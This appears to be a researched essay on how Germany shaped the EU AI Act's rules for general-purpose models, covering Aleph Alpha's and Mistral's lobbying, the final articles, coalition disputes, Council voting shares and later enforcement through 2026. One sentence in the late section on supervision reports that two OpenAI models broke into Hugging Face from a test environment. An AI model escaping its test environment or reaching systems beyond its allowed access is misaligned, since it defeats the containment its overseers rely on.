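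France had Mistral, which raised €105 million four weeks after its launch in spring 2023. Its ties to government were closer than Aleph Alpha's. Cédric O, a co-founding adviser and its main lobbyist, had been France's state secretary for digital affairs until 2022. He and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, both sat on the French government's committee on generative AI. O had called for more regulation as state secretary, but he later helped initiate an open letter from 150 European companies against the Parliament's plans, and wrote that the rules for foundation models would in effect ban European language models.

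The most direct testimony about lobbying also comes from France. Stanislas Polu, founder of the AI company Dust, attended a dinner with President Macron and later wrote that he had said something one week and seen the highest level of the state announce it the next. This is one guest's impression of events in Paris, but it could matter for Berlin because an anonymous source with knowledge of the trilogue told Corporate Europe Observatory that Germany increasingly supported the French position. If that source is right, Mistral may have influenced German policy through Paris at least as much as Aleph Alpha did directly.

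American companies lobbied the member states in writing. Andrulis had described them as supporters of strong regulation, but Microsoft asked governments to delete the references to independent experts from Article 28b, and Meta called the Act the wrong place to regulate copyright. Andrulis had raised both complaints in May. The American companies disagreed about tiers. Microsoft wrote in October that the Act should cover only the most capable models, while Google wanted the negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained these papers from the Swedish government, so they show what the companies sent to member states but not what officials in Berlin thought of them.

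Aleph Alpha most likely strengthened a position the government was already inclined to take. The ministry had a general worry about dependence, and a German developer who said the rules would hurt him gave it a concrete example. That example became more impressive on 6 November, when Aleph Alpha (2023) announced a financing round of more than $500 million, twelve days before the three governments circulated their paper. Without the company, Germany would probably still have preferred to regulate uses, but it would have had less reason to risk the whole Act over the question.

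### What became of the national developer

The negotiators reached their deal on 8 December 2023. Four days later, before the text was available, Aleph Alpha (2023) "moderately" welcomed it. The company wrote that recent changes were "likely to prevent overregulation in certain areas", but that the many undefined legal terms left smaller providers at risk. Andrulis was later more positive, calling the current version "fine" and crediting "a lot of work" with significant improvements at the end. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes this remark as a sign of the lobbyists' success. It shows that he was satisfied, but he did not say whose work he meant.

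Within a year the company had changed its business. It launched PhariaAI, a software package that it calls an operating system for generative AI. Companies and authorities use it to integrate AI into their own processes. Europe Alternatives' *Aleph Alpha*, an entry in an anonymous directory, dates the company's move away from training foundation models to 5 September 2024 and lists Luminous as discontinued.

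Aleph Alpha continued to train models after this turn. With PhariaAI, it released two general models of about seven billion parameters, together with the training code, for research and education. According to the same directory, it also trains models for BWI, the IT provider of the German armed forces. MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU’s code of practice for AI models* (2025) reports that the company signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. But it no longer offered what the ministry had hoped for in 2023, a German alternative to the most capable American models.

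Compliance costs can hardly explain the change of course, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect almost eleven months later, on 2 August 2025. Andrulis could answer that customers hold back long before rules apply, as he had told the Bundestag. But the Chinese finance site 中财网 reports in *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026) that Aleph Alpha's revenue in 2023 was below €1 million. If that figure is right, low revenue was a more basic problem.

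Aleph Alpha has continued to lobby. Its March 2025 register entry lists work towards a German implementing law with little bureaucracy, and the company was still registered in July 2026.

On 16 September 2026 Aleph Alpha signed an agreement to merge with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for businesses and governments. The deal was reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*) and still needed regulators' approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). The combined company is to keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha to take on*). The Heidelberg office would concentrate on research, while Cohere brings its own family of general models, Command.

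The German case for sparing a national developer rested largely on one company, Aleph Alpha, which stopped competing before the duties applied. The three governments could not have foreseen this in November 2023, when investors had just promised the company half a billion dollars. The French case has held up better, since Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion.

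## How did the coalition come to approve the compromise, and what had Germany gained?

Negotiators agreed on the AI Act late on 8 December 2023, after more than 37 hours of talks. Three weeks earlier, Germany, France and Italy had opposed binding duties on the developers of foundation models, but the deal included them. Germany still voted for it on 2 February 2024. The Economics and Justice Ministries had welcomed the deal from the beginning, but the Digital Ministry resisted it until three days before the vote.

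### The rules for models

The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models" for foundation models. Under Article 53, every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model the information they need. Providers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training.

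Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable or widely used that their failures could do damage across the EU. Providers must test these models, including with deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and secure the models against intruders.

A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations (Article 51). The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold on other grounds, such as the number of users. Franziska Brantner, the Green state secretary in the Economics Ministry, told the Bundestag's digital committee on 13 December that, as far as she had heard, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were above the threshold (Bundestag, *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung*, 2023). Both models were American,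 so the heavier duties did not at first threaten the companies that Berlin and Paris wanted to protect.

### How much of the three-country paper survived

The three governments had opposed a two-tier approach, but the Act has two tiers. Brantner told the committee that Germany had never wanted to keep models out of the law, only to use codes for the smaller ones. The first claim is fair, but the paper proposed codes for foundation models of every size, so her description was closer to the compromise than to Germany's position in November.

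The governments did better on documentation. The information that providers must now give downstream companies includes two of the items the governments had suggested for the model card: the number of parameters and the intended use. The card might have given those companies more information than the Act does, because the governments also suggested including bias studies and red-teaming results for every model. Under the Act, the fuller documentation goes only to the authorities, on request. The small firm with the biased recruitment software would therefore have a legal right to information about the model, but not necessarily to the test result it needs. The developer of an ordinary model still has no general duty to reduce bias.

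The codes in the Act resemble those in the paper mainly in name. The paper proposed codes of conduct in place of detailed legal duties, whereas a code of practice under Article 56 sets out how a provider can meet existing legal duties. A provider that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies.

The paper proposed delaying sanctions and limiting them to repeated breaches. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines became possible a year after the duties took effect, which gave providers a kind of grace period, but the Commission did not have to show repeated breaches to impose them.

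Supervision follows Spain's plan of early November. The Commission alone supervises model providers (Article 88), through its new AI Office. It can demand documents, examine a model itself and order changes or a withdrawal from the market (Articles 91 to 93). The paper, by contrast, proposed that a governance body "could" check the model cards. Article 89 does resemble the paper's reporting channel, since it lets a company that builds on a model complain about the model's provider.

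### Did German pressure keep the duties limited?

On the day of the vote, the Economics Ministry said the duties for models were limited and simple "not least due to the advocacy of the Federal Government" (BMWK, 2024). In December, Klaus Meyer-Cabri, a head of department in the Justice Ministry, had told the committee more specifically that the three-country initiative had led to lighter regulation of models than the European Parliament had originally intended.

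The compromise clearly limited developers' duties compared with Article 28b, the Parliament's list of duties for every developer. But the Parliament was ready to give up uniform duties by 24 October, before Habeck met his colleagues in Rome, and Spain's draft of 5 November already imposed few duties on ordinary models. Most of the reduction came from the system of tiers, which Germany opposed.

It is fairer to judge Germany's gains by what changed after that draft. Spain had wanted the most powerful models to be audited, whereas Article 55 requires testing but no outside auditor. The paper may also have influenced the inclusion of codes of practice. Brantner said that Germany had pushed for them because they are quicker to revise than legislation. The threshold shows no sign of a German gain, since 10^25 covers more models than the 10^26 that Spain had first considered, according to Philipp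 Hacker. France and Italy were pressing for the same things as Germany, so it is hard to isolate Germany's contribution even where the text became milder.

The compromise exempts developers who release their models openly from the documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. This exemption went against German wishes, and when an AfD member asked about it, Brantner replied that the government viewed it critically.

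The government could more fairly claim credit for some results outside the rules for models. It had proposed the rules on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test innovations under supervision, and it had wanted research and development left out of the Act. Brantner judged the outcome "sehr nah" (very close) to what Germany had asked for on both models and biometrics. Table.Media's *Political agreement on the AI Act* concluded instead that the hardest points had turned out differently from what the government wanted, which was closer to the truth, at least on models.

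### One voice, then two

The coalition had shown little public disagreement on this subject in the autumn. On 15 November, three days before the paper circulated, Anna Christmann, a Green member of parliament and the Economics Ministry's commissioner for start-ups, presented the government's position to the digital committee. She said the law should distinguish between developing models and applying them, and ask developers mainly for transparency. The priority, she added, was to conclude the negotiations, because companies needed to know the rules. Benjamin Brake, a head of department in Wissing's Digital Ministry, said the government was united on regulating AI. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023) records both statements.

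The coalition's members of parliament focused on other issues that day. Armand Zorn (SPD) pressed the ministries on how they would separate real-time from retrospective biometric identification, and whether a judge would have to approve the latter. Maximilian Mordhorst (FDP) praised the government for combining economic sense with civil rights. Joana Cotar, an independent member, raised the charge by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that Germany and France were torpedoing the talks to protect companies such as Aleph Alpha. Christmann did not clearly deny this, but answered that Berlin wanted the best conditions for those developing models in Europe.

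By 13 December the ministries were responding differently to the deal. Brantner and Meyer-Cabri appeared before the committee first and welcomed it, but noted that nobody had yet seen the full text. Wissing appeared after them, although the minutes print his session first. He declined to judge the result and repeated that he wanted to regulate applications, not the technology, because outdated rules could drive development abroad.

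Reinhard Brandl, of the opposition CDU/CSU, told Wissing that he liked his position but that the two officials had not mentioned it. Wissing replied that the ministries always found a common position very quickly, but seven weeks later the Chancellery had to find one for them.

Among the coalition parties, the Greens were the most satisfied. Tabea Rößner, who chaired the committee, said the deal created legal certainty, and Tobias Bacherle thanked the ministries for helping avert threatened blockades. Parsa Marvi (SPD) asked whether a threshold based on computing power made sense when the trend was towards smaller models. Mordhorst asked about loopholes for surveillance and thought the ban on emotion recognition could have gone further. Brandl's colleague Thomas Jarzombek was the harshest critic, calling the deal the "worst of both worlds" because it permitted biometric identification and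 burdened models with bureaucracy.

Asked about Wissing's earlier remark that having no Act would be less dramatic than having a bad one, Brantner had said he was absolutely right that it was better to keep negotiating than to accept a bad result. Meyer-Cabri added that the whole government would have to check the text once it arrived.

### What Wissing got

When the text came, the FDP had two complaints about it. On 12 January 2024 Table.Media reported that Svenja Hahn, an FDP member of the European Parliament, opposed it and found its rules on biometric recognition too permissive. Wissing, by contrast, complained that the Act regulated too much. Germany had been in a minority among the governments on biometric recognition. Meyer-Cabri had told the committee that there was no majority in the Council for a strict ban, and that France wanted the technology for the Olympic Games.

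The KI Bundesverband, an association of AI companies, feared that the Act would collapse. On 26 January it noted the sudden doubts about German approval "with some astonishment". It considered surveillance a matter for security policy that should be settled elsewhere.

By 29 January the SPD and the Greens supported the deal, Wissing's ministry still resisted it, and the Chancellery had intervened, according to Table.Media. The next day Wissing announced that the wrangling had ended in "an acceptable compromise". He said he had achieved improvements for small and medium-sized businesses but gave no details (Ersen, Rinke and Chambers, 2024, *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act*). Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024) quotes a promise that Germany would use "the maximum scope to avoid double regulation" when applying the Act.

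The most specific concession appears in a remark by Wissing's spokesman to Politico, which IAPP reproduces. The ministry had asked the Commission to clarify that the Act did not apply to AI in medical devices, but the final text does not grant this request. Medical devices are on the Act's list of regulated products, and AI in them counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside safety assessment. Wissing therefore seems to have received assurances about how Germany would apply the law, but no identifiable change to the law itself. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU: Member states unanimously approve AI Act*, gives a simpler reason for Wissing's retreat, his isolation in the coalition.

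The disagreements within the coalition cut across party lines. The three-country paper had begun with a Green minister in Rome, and Green officials defended it in parliament. Asked which ministry had written it, Meyer-Cabri said that it was the paper of the whole government. Marco Buschmann's FDP-led Justice Ministry and Habeck's ministry had negotiated the AI Act together. The dispute in January was between these two ministries and a third that had not negotiated the text, and it also divided the FDP. Buschmann's and Habeck's ministries jointly announced the German yes, and Buschmann called 2 February "a good day for innovation and for the fundamental rights in Europe".

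### Why the others needed Germany

If the ministries had failed to agree, Germany would normally have abstained. Its abstention alone would not have stopped the Act, because the other 26 states had about 81% of the EU's population, far above the 65% needed to pass it. But France, Italy and Austria also had doubts, and Slovakia wanted clarifications. To block the Act, at least four states with more than 35% of the population between them had to abstain or vote no. In early 2023 Germany had 18.8%, France 15.2%, Italy 13.1%, Austria 2.0% and Slovakia 1.2%.

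| States withholding a yes | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 47.1% | Passes, because a fourth state is missing |
| Germany, France, Italy, Austria | 49.1% | Blocked |
| France, Italy, Austria | 30.3% | Passes |
| France, Italy, Austria, Slovakia | 31.5% | Passes, because the share is too small |

Germany, France and Italy, which had written the November paper together, could have blocked the Act with Austria's support, because the remaining 23 states would have had only 50.9% of the EU's population, short of the 65% required.

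France, Italy, Austria and Slovakia could not form a blocking minority without Germany unless another state at least as large as the Netherlands joined them. Bertuzzi writes that Wissing's announcement on 30 January tipped the balance decisively against Paris.

France changed its position after Germany did. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, France secured regular updates of the systemic-risk threshold and a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble) on protecting business secrets. Austria recorded its concerns about data protection in a statement. All 27 ambassadors approved the text on 2 February. In the SPD-Fraktion's *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act* (2024), Marvi and Zorn said they were relieved. The ministers formally adopted the Act in May, according to the minutes of the Council of the EU (2024).

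### The rules and the German line since 2024

The Commission published the code of practice for models in July 2025, and the duties took effect that August. Meta refused to sign the code but was still bound by the duties, which it could have avoided under a system that relied on codes alone. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to examine models, restrict their sale and impose fines since 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

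Supervision has had an uneven start. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

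Germany's government under Friedrich Merz (CDU), a coalition with the SPD that took office in May 2025, has also put growth first. In November 2025 it joined France in asking for a one-year delay to the rules for high-risk systems. In *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, a comment on the government's digital summit a year later, Leisegang (2026) complains that the summit again covered growth and the use of data when it could have covered AI regulation.

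The main argument has moved from models to products. In the 2026 negotiations on amending the Act, known as the AI omnibus, negotiators disagreed over whether AI in industrial products should come under the Act or only under each sector's safety law. Being covered by both was the "double regulation" that Wissing had promised to avoid. Talks stalled over the issue in April (Bracy, *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*). The deal of 7 May removed the overlap for machinery, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles. The German digital association Bitkom (2026) welcomed this but said that double regulation remained in other fields where relief was needed.

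The Council gave its final approval on 29 June (Heuking, *AI Omnibus 2026*, 2026). The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. Enforcement of the model rules, which Germany had fought hardest in 2023, began on schedule.
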